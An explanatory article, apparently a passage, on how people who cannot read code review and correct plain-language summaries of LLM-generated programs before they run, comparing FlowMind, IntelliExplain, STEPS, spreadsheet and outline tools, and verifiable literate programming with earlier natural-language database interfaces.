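# Plain-language summaries of generated code: how non-programmers review and correct an LLM's workflow before it runs

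## Why a person who cannot read code is asked to approve it

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. It can write computer code, but many people who now ask for code cannot read the result. One way to give them some control is to translate the code into plain language and let them approve or correct that description before the code runs.

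An office worker at an investment firm might want to know the ratio of gross commission to net assets for one bond fund. *FlowMind* (Zeng, Rahimi and colleagues, 2023) tests a system on questions like this, using an LLM to write a new program for each one. The program has to find the annual filing that covers the fund, extract the section about that fund, find two numbers in it and divide one by the other. This might take twenty lines of Python, a common programming language. The office worker must then decide whether to run the program, because no one else is there to do it.

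A workflow is a program that carries out a user's task as a sequence of steps. Most of the steps are calls to an API (application programming interface), a documented set of functions that a program may call. The API for the fund questions had six functions. One takes the name of a fund and returns the filing that contains it, another returns the relevant block of text, and a third extracts a named number from that block. Specialists wrote and tested these functions, and the model works only from short descriptions of their inputs and outputs, so it never handles the firm's data. The individual functions are therefore fairly safe, but nobody has tested the order in which the model arranges them or what the program passes to each.

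Older office automation did not have this gap. Companies use robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed clerical procedure, for jobs such as data entry and invoice processing. Experts define the procedure in advance, from business rules or by observing employees at their computers. Zeng and colleagues point out that this approach fails when a request is spontaneous, because no one has defined a procedure for it. A firm that will put ten thousand invoices through one workflow can pay a specialist to check it first, but no one will check a workflow written a minute ago to answer a single question unless the person who asked does.

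It is hard to say how many people are in this position. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that 63% of people who practise "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to a model, are non-programmers. The estimate is second-hand and the activity is loosely defined, but even if the figure is far too high, the group is not small.

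### Kinds of error

Anyone can see when a program crashes, but an error is harder to notice when the program runs to the end and produces a plausible result.

An intent error occurs when the program does something other than what the user wanted, though the code may run without fault. Suppose the office worker asks about gross commission, but the program instead divides the fund's total purchases by its net assets.

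In an implementation error, the approach is right but the code carries it out wrongly, for example by misusing a function. Suppose the extraction function returned net assets in thousands of dollars and the program treated the number as dollars. The plan would match what the office worker had in mind, but the ratio would be off by a factor of a thousand.

A request is underspecified when it leaves a choice open, and the model then makes that choice without asking. The office worker never mentioned a year, so the program takes the latest filing. This is an intent error only if the worker meant a different filing. Testing the program against the original request would not expose that error, because the request doesn't specify a year.

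Yuan and colleagues had two LLMs, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, attempt 148 tasks from BigCodeBench-Hard, a benchmark of Python problems with complicated instructions, and collected about 200 bugs from each. Two experienced programmers examined every bug independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. Between 17% and 18% of the bugs lay in details specific to Python, such as the choice of a library function, the meaning of its arguments or the handling of what it returns. A layperson would struggle to judge these, because they could understand a clear description of a function call and still not know whether it was the right one. Someone could in principle recognise the rest from a plain-language account of the program. The biggest source of bugs in that group was underspecification, at 43.6% to 46.7%. A program might drop records that the user expected to keep, or return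 a fallback value where the user would have wanted an error message. Other programs left out a step, added a needless one, or used the wrong value.

These shares come from benchmark prompts, where a program counted as "wrong" if it failed the benchmark's tests. Underspecification in this study therefore means that the model's guess differed from the test writer's choice. A one-line request from an office probably leaves more unspecified than a benchmark's detailed instructions do, so underspecification could well account for a larger share of errors there.

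The boundary of the category is also less clear than the percentages make it look. When a prompt omitted only a convention that people in the field generally take for granted, Yuan and colleagues classified the bug as missing domain knowledge instead. Whether a request for "net assets" without a date is underspecified or the model lacks domain knowledge therefore depends on what fund administrators normally assume, and the person who cannot read the code may be the only one involved who knows that.

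### Answers and actions

A wrong ratio does harm only when somebody relies on it. Before then, the office worker may notice that it looks odd, compare it with a published figure, or ask again, since rerunning the program takes little effort. But a workflow that emails clients, pays an invoice or deletes records has its effect while it runs.

The same ambiguity can do more harm in a command that deletes data than in one that retrieves it. *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases*, a 1983 Texas Instruments paper by Thompson, Ross and colleagues, includes among its examples a command to delete the parts whose status is between 10 and 20. The word "between" leaves unclear whether 10 and 20 are included. If the command were to find those parts, a wrong guess would produce a list with a few extra rows, and the user might notice. With "delete", the extra rows are gone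 before the user can notice. Backups help with deleted rows, but not with a message that a client has already read.

In review before execution, a person approves, rejects or corrects a program before it takes effect. The case for it is strongest for this second kind of program because of the consequences of running one. The fund questions do not test this argument, since all 600 are only requests for information.

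### What the person can check

The easiest course is to trust the code, which is tempting but leaves everything unchecked. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) note that beginners may struggle to follow generated code and, lacking confidence, defer to the machine over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. They cite an earlier classroom study in which many students accepted incorrect code.

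Another option is to run the program and judge its output. This works poorly for programs, though it works well enough for generated pictures or music, where, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, a person with no training can quickly tell whether they like the result. One output shows only how the program behaved on one occasion, so the office worker doesn't learn what it would do with a fund that has two filings or none. Wrong output also doesn't always look wrong. Someone who asked for a ratio because they didn't know it has no more reason to suspect 0.004 than 0.006. Yuan and colleagues make the same complaint about data-science programs, whose results are often statistical and hard to judge from examples. If a program makes payments or deletes data, the user sees the output only after any damage is done, unless someone has set up a trial run that changes nothing.

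A system can also ask the user questions before it writes any code, such as which year, which fund, and what to do about missing values. This resolves underspecification in the request if the system asks about the right things, but it cannot catch errors the model makes while writing the program.

The remaining option is to read a summary, meaning any text in ordinary language that describes what the generated program does, from a single sentence to a line-by-line rendering. It is the only option that shows the program's actual steps to a person who knows the subject before the program runs. An office worker who reads "divide total purchases by net assets" has a fair chance of objecting if that calculation is wrong. But the check depends on the reader's attention and the summary's accuracy. If an LLM writes the summary freely, it may leave out the detail that is wrong, or describe the intended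 step perfectly when the code misuses a library function.

A person who finds a mistake also has to say what should change. Nguyen and colleagues isolated this difficulty in a laboratory experiment with 120 university students who had completed one introductory programming course. Each student saw examples of inputs and outputs for 8 problems, drawn from a pool of 48 at the level of that course, and described the desired program to an LLM in words. Software tested the resulting code automatically, so the students never had to judge whether it was correct. They still struggled to write the descriptions and to repair them after a failure. The researchers conclude that the whole task must be very hard for true novices, who would have to judge correctness as well. That seems likely, but it is an inference, because the experiment deliberately removed the judging step and the students described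 problems they were given rather than tasks from their own work.

### Before language models

Giving the code to someone who can read it would solve much of this, and for a long time offices had little alternative. But by 1981 there were already too few such people. In his Turing Award lecture, *Relational Database* (1981), Codd, the IBM researcher who devised the now standard way of storing data in linked tables, warned that users' demand for new programs was growing faster than data processing departments could meet it. Part of his remedy was to give users direct access to the data.

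In his 1974 paper "Seven Steps to Rendezvous with the Casual User" (quoted in jpmonteiro's newsletter essay *Codd's Dream*), Edgar Codd argued that occasional users must be able to ask for what they want in their native language, and that designers should not assume they remember anything from their last session. He went on to build a system named Rendezvous. *RENDEZVOUS Version 1* (Codd, Arnold and colleagues, 1978) presented the first version as an experiment in helping casual users formulate queries in English. According to Templeton and Burger's 1983 paper, *Problems in Natural-Language Interface to DSMS with Examples from EUFID*, Rendezvous used a dialogue with the user to clarify the question, and did not send the formal query to the database until the user was satisfied with the system's interpretation. Users were reviewing a database query before it ran, much as they are now asked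 to review a Python program.

There was good reason to want queries paraphrased in plain language. In *The REMIT System for Paraphrasing Relational Query Expressions into Natural Language*, Lowden and De Roeck cite a 1975 study of people who wrote queries in a formal language called Query by Example. Of the queries analysed, 27% were valid but did not match the question the user believed they had asked. Users made these intent errors while writing the queries themselves, with no model involved.

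The first objection to the remedy is almost as old as the remedy itself. Thompson and colleagues complained that dialogues like Rendezvous make people read restatements of their own queries, which people have some trouble comparing with their original wording. They gave no figures, but the problem is central to the method, since a restatement protects only people who can see how it differs from what they meant. Their own system avoided the comparison by having users build each sentence from menus that offered only words the system could handle at that point. If a finished sentence could still mean two things, the screen showed the readings with indentation and numbering, so that users could see, for instance, which of two sets of courses a condition applied to.

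Lowden and De Roeck kept the restatement and worked on its quality. Their system, REMIT, which they built at the University of Essex and presented in 1986, produced its English from the formal query rather than the user's original sentence, so the text described what the database would evaluate. It translated the same "less than" sign as "cheaper than" for prices and "before" for dates. Logical structure was harder to express, because a condition such as "a and b and either c or both d and e" depends on brackets that a plain English sentence lacks. Lowden and De Roeck found that adding punctuation and extra words made the sentence illegible, so they printed the parts on separate, indented lines instead. REMIT also needed a hand-made model of each database, containing the nouns and verbs that suited its contents.

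*λόγος* (2012) describes a system that translates queries in SQL, the standard database language, into prose by tracing a graph of the query and filling in text templates. One use the paper gives is letting people check what a query means before they submit it.

Literate programming, which Donald Knuth introduced in 1984, joined prose and code for a different purpose, to help other people understand the program. The programmer writes both in one document, in whatever order best conveys the ideas. As Yuan and colleagues recount, a tool named WEAVE then produces readable documentation from that document, and another named TANGLE produces the code for the machine. The programmer writes the explanation as free-form prose, which can describe the code incorrectly. In the system that Yuan and colleagues built on this idea in 2026, software derives the text from the finished code, mostly by fixed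 rules, and people read it to find mistakes.

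## The basic loop: generate, summarise, correct, run

Zeng and colleagues presented FlowMind, the J.P. Morgan AI Research system behind the fund questions, in November 2023. A single LLM writes the program, summarises it for the user and rewrites it if the user objects. The system has no fixed rules for turning code into text. Apart from the functions that the program can call, it needs little more than two prompts, which makes it a convenient example of the whole loop.

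JPMorgan Chase also applied for a US patent on the idea in August 2023. The patent, *Method and System for Automatic Workflow Generation by Large Language Models* (2025), covers workflows that an LLM generates and then revises from feedback. A newer system, also called FlowMind (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), carries out the task first and then reconstructs a workflow from the record of what it did. Its "summarize" step produces a graph of tool calls rather than a text for a layperson, and because this step comes after the first run, nobody can use it to review that run beforehand.

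### The opening prompt

Before the user asks anything, the J.P. Morgan system sends the model a prompt that Zeng and colleagues call a "lecture". It starts with an instruction to imagine working with a document bot that answers requests for information. It then lists functions, with the inputs of each and a sentence on what it returns. The prompt ends with an instruction to wait for a question and then write Python code that uses these functions to answer it.

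The answers are in Form N-CEN, a report that US investment companies file every year. The SEC's *NCEN Data Sets*, a guide from the US securities regulator, lists separate items for a fund's custodian (the firm that holds its assets), its pricing services and the brokers that earned the most commission from it. One company's report can cover many funds. The model has six functions for working with the reports:

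| Function | Input | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `get_all_reports` | none | all the N-CEN reports |
| `get_report` | a fund's name | the report that contains the fund |
| `segment_report` | a report | the report divided into blocks, one for each fund |
| `fetch_block` | a report and a fund's name | the block about that fund |
| `extract_entity` | a block and a label such as "custodian" | the name of the company in that role |
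| `extract_value` | a block and the name of a value such as "gross commission" | the number |

To answer a question about one fund, a program calls `get_report`, then `fetch_block`, then one of the two extraction functions. Other questions take more work. For example, one test question was which funds AlphaMark Advisors manages. To answer it, a program has to go through every report, divide each one into blocks and look up the adviser in every block.

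Some of the choices that affect the answer are made inside functions whose code the model isn't given. `get_report` accepts an approximate match for the fund's name and returns the fund's most recent report, which is convenient when a user misspells the name or doesn't care about the year. But the description in the prompt mentions neither behaviour, so the user won't learn from the model's summary that the program will use the closest name or ignore older filings.

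### A fund with "February" in its name

When a question arrives, the model writes the code. The system then sends its second prompt, which begins "Could you provide a concise high-level summary of the flow of code?" and then asks the model to take feedback and check whether the code needs to change. The user reads the summary and either approves the program or replies in ordinary language, and the model revises the code if necessary. The review is optional, and without it the system runs the first version.

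When the model writes the summary, it can draw on both the user's question and its own code. FlowMind doesn't require it to use the code alone, whereas REMIT's designers took the stricter approach of basing descriptions of database queries only on the queries themselves. FlowMind relies on the model to describe its own code correctly, and Zeng and colleagues report no check of the summary against the program.

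Zeng and colleagues illustrate the loop with a question about the "total purchase sale", a single figure in the report, for the FT Cboe Vest U.S. Equity Deep Buffer ETF – February. An ETF is a fund whose shares trade on an exchange. The model took "February" to be the month for which the user wanted the figure. Its summary had three steps:

1. Get the report for the specified fund.
2. Fetch the fund's block from that report.
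3. Extract the total purchase sale value "for the specified month".

Only the last four words of the summary reveal the error. The user replied that the month had nothing to do with the question and was "just part of the fund name". The revised program uses "February" only in the name it passes to `get_report`, and its extraction step requests the total purchase sale without specifying a month.

This was an intent error, and the user could correct it without knowing anything about code. The reply only supplies a fact about the fund, the kind of fact someone at an investment firm might well know.

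They would need to have it, though. First Trust, the fund's investment adviser, launched the fund in 2020 as part of a "February Series". The fund aims to shield investors from part of the stock market's losses over successive periods of about a year. According to First Trust's *FT Vest U.S. Equity Deep Buffer ETF*, a page about the fund under its newer name, one of these periods ran from 24 February 2025 to 20 February 2026. A reader who recognises the series would see at once that "the specified month" is wrong. A reader who knows the form might also wonder why a program would look for a monthly figure in an annual report. But someone who knew neither could easily approve the summary, because the question contained a month's name and a program that accounts for it sounds careful.

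The phrase "the specified fund" is also a weakness, because the reader can't see from it which name the program will use. First Trust launched the February fund alongside the FT Cboe Vest U.S. Equity Buffer ETF – February, whose name lacks only the word "Deep". If the program had looked up that fund by mistake, the first two steps of the summary could have read the same. Printing the actual name would have added a few words and let the user check it against the question.

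### The 600 questions

To test the system, Zeng and colleagues downloaded 8,548 N-CEN reports filed in the three years before May 2023. They kept only the most recent filing for each fund, which left 2,794 reports on about 12,000 funds. They used these to build NCEN-QA, a data set of 600 questions with known answers, split into three sets of 200.

The easy questions ask for one fact about one fund, such as its custodian. The intermediate questions each require a calculation, such as the ratio of gross commission to net assets. The hard questions concern several funds. About 70 of them ask for a total across a few named funds, and about 130 ask which funds use a particular company. The longest correct list of funds has 12 entries.

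A numerical answer counted as correct if it matched the known figure after rounding. A list of names had to include every correct name. Zeng and colleagues mention no penalty for extra names, so a program that returned too many funds may have been marked correct.

The researchers used gpt-3.5-turbo throughout, an OpenAI model long since replaced by far stronger ones. They set its temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to zero. They compared the full system with a method that writes no code, and with versions that each had one part of the opening prompt removed or spoiled. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

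| Method | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system with user feedback | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Full system without feedback | 99.5 | 99.0 | 89.5 |
| No context sentence | 88.0 | 91.0 | 67.8 |
| Meaningless names for the inputs | 58.0 | 52.5 | 28.6 |
| No instruction to write code | 2.5 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Retrieval without code | 63.5 | 28.0 | 8.5 |

(Two of the figures for hard questions, 67.8% and 28.6%, do not correspond to a whole number of answers out of 200. Both would fit 199 questions, but Zeng and colleagues give no explanation.)

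The retrieval method, a common way to answer questions from documents in 2023, finds the fund blocks most similar in text to the question and passes them to the model, which answers directly. The model received one block for an easy or intermediate question and three for a hard one, and the researchers had to cut long blocks to fit its input limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments). The model sometimes received the wrong block, invented facts or got the arithmetic wrong.

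The retrieval method had little chance on many hard questions, because it couldn't reliably list 12 funds from excerpts that covered about three. The comparison is good evidence that running a program works better than retrieving a few excerpts when searching thousands of filings. It doesn't show whether the plain-language summary helps, because FlowMind beat the retrieval method by a wide margin before any user gave feedback.

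### Why a few well-named functions help

The model relied on the wording of the function list. In the version with meaningless names, the researchers replaced `get_report(fund_name)` with `get_report(x)`. Accuracy on the easy questions fell from 99.5% to 58.0%, even though the description still identified x as a fund. The programs often called the wrong function or passed it the wrong input.

With six functions, the model only has to choose which to call, in what order, and what to pass to each. An input named `fund_name` makes the last choice almost automatic. The difficult work, such as finding a number in a long filing, happens inside code that specialists have already tested. If the model had to write that code too, it would have many more opportunities to make mistakes. A current model might cope much better with an input named `x`, so the drop may be smaller now than it was in 2023,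 but having fewer decisions to make helps any model.

The names should also make the summary easier to write. In the February example, each step of the summary corresponds to one function call and nearly repeats the function's name. The call to `fetch_block`, for instance, is summarised as fetching the fund's block. The model had very little to condense, so it had little need to leave anything out. A program that searched the raw filing might run to dozens of lines, and a "concise high-level summary" would have to skip most of them, possibly including the faulty one. This is an inference from how the system works, because Zeng and colleagues scored only the final answers and did not test how changing the names affected the summaries.

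Good names have drawbacks too. The people who built the functions chose them, so the user reads about "blocks", a word that means nothing to someone who has only seen the printed report. A name can also suggest that a function does more than it can. `extract_value` sounds as if it could extract any value, and some programs for the intermediate and hard questions used it to look up the "gross commission ratio". The function could not supply a ratio, so those programs should have extracted two numbers and divided one by the other. Other programs looked up "purchase" and "sale" separately, although "purchase sale" is one term in the report.

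Six functions is also very few, since a large company may have hundreds of internal functions, many with similar names. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a future version could search a big library and show the model only the functions relevant to the task. The model would then depend on that search, and if the search missed a better function, a user could not tell from the summary.

### What the feedback result can and cannot show

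Without feedback, the system gave 24 wrong answers out of 600: 1 to an easy question, 2 to intermediate questions and 21 to hard ones. With feedback, 8 wrong answers remained, all to hard questions, and overall accuracy rose from 96.0% to 98.7%. The February question was presumably the easy one that the system got wrong.

Removing two thirds of the errors is a substantial improvement, but Zeng and colleagues don't say who gave the feedback, how much those people knew about the functions, or whether they had already seen the right answer. They also report no study of independent users.

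This matters a great deal for errors with the extraction functions. Suppose an office worker asks for the ratio of gross commission to net assets and reads that the program will "extract the gross commission ratio from the fund's block". (The example is invented, since Zeng and colleagues print only the February summary.) The summary matches the request, so the worker would object only if they knew that the report contains no such ratio or noticed that the summary never mentions division. Someone who built the functions would spot this implementation error immediately.

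A reviewer may also have learned of a mistake from a failed run. A program that looks for a value missing from the report might stop with an error message or return nothing. If the reviewer saw that happen, the summary at most helped to locate the mistake. Zeng and colleagues do not describe what the reviewers saw before they replied.

The 8 remaining errors are just as hard to interpret. The summary may not have shown what was wrong, the reviewer may have overlooked it, or the model may have failed to apply a good correction. A better summary would fix the first problem but not the last, and a score based only on final answers cannot distinguish the three causes.

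It is also unclear whether anyone reviewed the 576 programs that were already right. A reviewer who misreads a correct summary can give feedback that leads the model to break a correct program. If reviewers had spoiled 3% of those programs, they would have created about 17 new errors and wiped out the gain of 16. The test could not have shown this effect if the researchers gave feedback only on answers they knew were wrong. An actual user doesn't know in advance which programs are wrong. On the easy questions, that user would have read 199 summaries of correct programs for every one that needed an objection.

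## How code is turned into text a layperson can read

FlowMind prompted the model only for a "concise high-level summary", which left the content up to the model, and in the February example the summary omitted the fund's name. Other systems control the text more tightly, either by giving the model narrower instructions or by translating the code with fixed rules that leave the model little or no control over the wording.

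### Descriptions that a model writes

The simplest procedure is to give a chat model the code and ask for an explanation, without specifying its length or vocabulary. Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024), in *INTELLIEXPLAIN*, watched ten students with little or no programming experience work this way with GPT-3.5-turbo. In about 87% of their conversations, the students asked for a complete explanation of the code. The explanations generally matched the code, but half the students found them too long or complex. Many also got stuck on terms such as JOIN, a database keyword, and recursion, where a function calls itself. In 37.5% of the database conversations, students asked what a technical term meant.

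In *Natural Language Outlines for Code*, Shi, Altınbüken and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that simply asking Gemini or ChatGPT for a summary usually produces long paragraphs, often longer than the code they explain.

Yan and colleagues built IntelliExplain, a system that uses a model to explain code. If the code is an SQL query, the model turns it back into a question. The prompt contains the query, the user's original question, 13 worked examples that the researchers wrote, and an instruction to phrase the new question in a similar style to the original. The user then compares the two questions. One test question was how many different left-handed winners had taken part in the WTA Championships, a tennis tournament. The restated question included the words "but their opponents were not left-handed", which showed that the query had added a condition.

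Thompson and colleagues complained in 1983 that people struggle to compare a restatement with their own wording. Matching the style of the user's question may help. Yan and colleagues report that participants found mismatched concepts more easily when both questions had a similar structure, but give no figures. But the model can match the style only because it sees the original question, so it might repeat what the user asked instead of describing what the query does.

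A restated question also reveals little about how a longer program works. If the model understood the request but made a logic error, the restatement could still look perfect. For Python programs, IntelliExplain therefore asks the model for a description that is "accurate, concise, and easily understood by non-programmers". The prompt contains eight example programs with human-written descriptions, followed by the new program. It leaves out the user's question, so the model has to rely on the code.

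The resulting description begins with the program's purpose and then goes through its logic. In one published example, the program checks whether a number is not prime by "iterating through all numbers from 2 to the square root" of that number and testing whether any of them divides it evenly. Another example includes the phrase "the element at the k-1 index position". A beginner could follow the first with some effort, but the second is barely easier to read than the code. Asking a model to write for non-programmers evidently doesn't remove all the jargon.

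### Fixed rules for database queries

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present a system called STEPS in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*. It describes database queries without using a language model. Instead, it uses syntax-directed translation, which turns code into text by fixed rules attached to the programming language's grammar. STEPS first parses the query into a syntax tree, a map of its grammatical structure, and splits the query into clauses. It then replaces each keyword, operator and name in a clause with a stock phrase. Finally, it numbers the clauses in the order the database runs them.

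Suppose an office worker wants to know which advisers manage more than five large funds. The SQL might be:

```sql
SELECT adviser FROM funds WHERE net_assets > 1000000
GROUP BY adviser HAVING COUNT(*) > 5
```

Under the published rules, this would become roughly:

1. In table funds
2. Keep the records where the net assets is greater than 1000000
3. Group the records based on the adviser
4. Keep the groups where the number of records is greater than 5
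5. Return the adviser

The English is stiff, but every condition in the query appears in the list. The reordering also helps, because SQL puts what to return first, although the database processes that part only after filtering and grouping. The readable column names come from a separate list that someone prepares once for each database. Without it, the reader sees the raw names.

An earlier system described queries with 57 handmade templates. Tian and colleagues criticise this approach because such templates can't handle every query. STEPS builds its sentences from much smaller pieces, so it can describe combinations that nobody planned for. When one query contains another, STEPS introduces them with "Start the first query" and "Start the second query".

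STEPS's rules cover only the SQL keywords in Spider, a benchmark of database questions. Spider contains no commands that add, change or delete data, so STEPS has no phrases for them, even though these are the operations where review before execution matters most. Tian and colleagues say adding the missing rules would be straightforward. That seems right for the wording, since "Delete the records where" is no harder to write than "Keep the records where".

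### Text that doubles as a command

Reading such steps might also teach users how to phrase their next request. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) addresses a problem called abstraction matching. Even users who know exactly what they want have to word it at a level of detail the system can act on. The paper's solution, grounded abstraction matching, turns the request into code and then the code back into an instruction in ordinary words. The user can edit this instruction, which is meant to produce the same action if sent back unchanged.

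Researchers built a Microsoft Excel add-in in which OpenAI's Codex model wrote Python code for working with tables. Users never saw the code. Instead, a separate rule-based program translated it into plain language.

The translator first works out what kind of value each part of the code handles. Square brackets after the name of a table can pick out a column, while square brackets after a piece of text pick out a letter. A translation based on grammar alone would describe both the same way. Knowing the kind of value also lets the translator write "first letter" instead of "first element" and leave out code that means nothing to someone who doesn't know Python.

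It then attaches a stock phrase to each operation. A chain of operations on one column becomes a list of instructions. An operation that combines two values, such as a division, becomes a single descriptive line.

In the researchers' example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and types "calculate average mission length". The system adds a column of results, but some cells are empty. The plain-language translation shows that the code creates a column called "Mission Length" and fills it with "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count 'STS' from column Missions". STS was the label for Space Shuttle flights, so the program has counted only those. The journalist changes the step to count the commas in the list of missions and add one, which works for every row.

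Because the text has to work for both a reader and a model, the researchers sometimes had to choose between wording that suited one and wording that suited the other. For a code model, "string" precisely identifies a value as text, but the word means nothing to most spreadsheet users, so the researchers used "text" after checking that the model still interpreted it correctly. Counting was harder because Python numbers the items in a list from 0. When someone asked the model for "the item in position 1", it fetched the second item. The researchers made the software add 1 to such numbers before showing them to users and subtract 1 before sending them back to the model.

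They also tested whether the instructions reproduced the same action. They generated code from a request, translated it into an instruction, generated new code from that instruction, and compared the two programs' results. The results matched about 85% of the time, both for 126 questions based on an online help forum and for 191 requests from the later user study. In the remaining cases, the instruction may still have described the original code correctly, but the model generated code from it that behaved differently. A system that regenerated the program from an approved instruction could therefore run something the user had not approved.

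### What spreadsheet users did with it

Liu and colleagues tested the method with 24 people. Half used the add-in with translated steps. The other half used a version without translations that prompted them to split the task into steps, state the kind of result they expected and check that their request didn't rely on outside knowledge. The comparison was demanding because these are established ways to get better code from a model.

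Everyone completed all three tasks. The group with translations averaged 32 minutes 38 seconds and the other group averaged 27 minutes 51 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the third task, the group with translations needed 4.5 attempts on average and the other group needed 2.4, a difference the researchers also report as not significant. The groups gave similar ratings for mental effort and usability. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

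The two groups corrected failed requests differently. People who saw translations moved on to the next step 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group, because they could tell when the system had completed part of the task. People without translations broke the problem into steps themselves 13 times, compared with once among those who saw translations.

Liu and colleagues report strong statistical evidence for this difference in habits, with a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far counts differ) of 70.3. Their published counts give that figure if one treats the second group's counts as exact expected values. A standard comparison of two samples gives about 29, and a value that high would still arise by chance only about 6 times in 1,000. Both calculations assume that the rewrites were independent, but 24 people produced hundreds of them.

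The most convincing evidence comes from individual cases. One task was to find how many times New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, the annual American football final. Codex sometimes counted the games New Orleans had hosted instead. Participants would have seen only a number without the translation, which began with "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans". One participant said they saw the mistake immediately and redirected the system to the column of winners.

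Participants also said that the steps made them more confident, and 7 of the 12 learned words and phrases that the system handled well. But since both groups completed everything, we can't tell from the study whether their judgement improved along with their confidence. The study is also weak evidence about people who can't program, because only three of the 24 participants had little or no programming experience, while 14 described themselves as moderately or highly experienced.

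### Outlines and adjustable summaries

Shi and colleagues at Google designed natural language outlines for professional developers. An outline divides a program into consecutive sections and describes each one in a short statement. It can appear on its own or as comments between the lines of code.

A model can make an outline by copying the program and inserting comments, but it may change the code while copying. The researchers also tried numbering the lines and asking the model only for the outline statements and the line numbers where they belong. This method can't alter the program and is four to five times faster because the model writes less, but its outlines were slightly worse.

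The people who had contributed 30 real functions to the test rated 80% of the outlines produced with Gemini 1.5 Pro and the copying method completely correct, and only one incorrect. Their ratings are credible evidence of accuracy because they knew the code well, but they don't show that a layperson would understand the outlines. Shi and colleagues also deliberately leave out details that a developer can look up in the code, which a non-programmer can't do.

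*NaturalEdit* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader choose how much detail to see. It shows a summary as a paragraph or a bulleted list, at levels from a general overview to a line-by-line account. Selecting part of the summary highlights the corresponding code. The system was tested by twelve experienced developers, who could check the highlighted code whenever they doubted the summary.

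The adjustable detail is the more promising feature for someone who can't read code, because they could start with an overview and expand the part that matters. But an overview may not mention that the program deletes incomplete records, so they would have no particular reason to ask for more detail there.

### Verifiable literate programming

Tang and colleagues object that systems such as STEPS and grounded abstraction matching depend on predefined rules for narrow kinds of program. A database query uses a small set of operations, while an ordinary Python program can do almost anything. In verifiable literate programming, Yuan and colleagues nevertheless applied fixed rules to general Python and used a model only for the parts the rules handle badly.

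The researchers first designed a restricted form of English. Its grammar is LALR(1), which means software can parse text from left to right while looking only one word or symbol ahead. Every valid sentence has exactly one grammatical structure. To make the sentences sound natural, they studied 200 pairs of programs and English descriptions, along with earlier work on how people write instructions for computers.

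The translation starts from the program's syntax tree. Software walks through the tree and applies a rule to each part, often combining several nested pieces of code into one sentence. The published examples include:

| Part of the program | Text |
|---|---|
| Loop | `For each document in document_collection, extract keywords from document and append to kw_list` |
| Condition | `If (volatility_index exceeds threshold by 10 percent) and (min_score > 50), is_valid = true` |
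| Operation | `Normalize input_values with scale = 2.0 then return to normalized` |
| Property | `At this point, assume that unsorted_score_list.length > 0` |

Arithmetic stays in symbols, because the researchers expect readers to know them. The rules also copy variable names from the code.

A sentence with only one grammatical structure can still be ambiguous to a reader. In the condition above, "exceeds threshold by 10 percent" could mean exactly 10 percent or at least 10 percent. "Return to normalized" means that the program stores the result under the name `normalized`, but someone who doesn't know the convention might think something goes back to normal.

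#### Where the rules stop

Rules can't translate some code well. A library function may have a cryptic name, and a short formula that tells the program how to sort a list can take many forms. The software marks such code as `python_level` blocks. For each block, an LLM writes a short verb phrase, such as "compute a distance matrix", using the function's documentation if it exists. The rules still determine everything around the phrase, including the inputs, where the result goes and the conditions under which the step happens.

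The model has much less freedom than it would when writing a summary, because it can't leave out a condition or move a step. But it can still describe a function by what the programmer presumably wanted it to do, rather than by what it does. A mistake here is awkward because about one in six of the bugs Yuan and colleagues examined were specific to Python.

They did not separately test whether the text was faithful to the code, arguing that fixed rules enforce most of that faithfulness. This argument is reasonable for the parts that follow rules, provided the translation software has no bugs. It is much weaker for the verb phrases, and a separate check of those would have been useful.

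#### Properties in place of algorithms

Even a perfect line-by-line translation of a complicated algorithm would be hard to follow. The system therefore encourages the model that writes the code to state properties, which are conditions that must hold before, during or after a function runs. For a sorting function, the properties can be that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input. A reader can judge these conditions without knowing any sorting algorithm. Software later tests the code against them.

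But the conditions have to be complete. If the only condition were that the output be in order, a function that returned an empty list would satisfy it. The same model writes the code and the conditions, so it may omit the same requirement from both. A layperson would then have to notice that a condition was missing, which is harder than noticing that one is wrong.

#### Folding the text

Longer programs produce longer translations. On a benchmark of trading strategies taken from finance papers, the published figures imply programs of roughly 220 to 330 lines on average, depending on the model. Few people would read all of a translation that long, so the display groups the text into collapsible blocks, one for each function or class (a bundle of related data and functions). When a function calls itself, the display expands it at most two levels deep. The system also opens the blocks that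 contain doubtful lines, which it finds by comparing the text with the user's request.

### One program in four forms

Suppose the office worker asks, "Which funds spend more than 1% of their net assets on commission?" and the model writes this program:

```python
def high_commission_funds(funds):
    results = []
    for fund in funds:
        if fund.net_assets is None:
            continue
        ratio = fund.gross_commission / fund.net_assets
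        if ratio >= 0.01:
            results.append((fund.name, ratio))
    results.sort(key=lambda item: item[1], reverse=True)
    return results[:10]
```

The program makes several choices the worker didn't ask for. It ignores funds with no figure for net assets, includes funds at exactly 1%, and returns at most ten. The following texts are hand-written illustrations based on each system's published examples, and the systems might word them differently.

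**Restated request.** Which ten funds spend the largest share of their net assets on gross commission, if that share is at least 1%?

**Short description.** This program finds the funds with the highest commission costs. It skips any fund with no net assets figure and divides gross commission by net assets for the rest. It keeps the funds where the result is at least 0.01, sorts them from highest to lowest and returns the first ten.

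**Outline.**
- Calculate the commission ratio for each fund.
- Keep the funds with high ratios.
- Return the top funds in order.

**Verifiable literate programming.**

```text
There is a high_commission_funds function, whose input
  is a list named funds, whose output is a list.
results = empty list
For each fund in funds:
    If fund.net_assets is missing, skip to the next fund.
    ratio = fund.gross_commission / fund.net_assets
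    If ratio >= 0.01, append (fund.name, ratio) to results.
Sort results by ratio from highest to lowest.
Return the first 10 items of results.
```

| Detail | Restated request | Short description | Outline | Verifiable literate programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores funds with no net assets figure | No | Yes | No | Yes |
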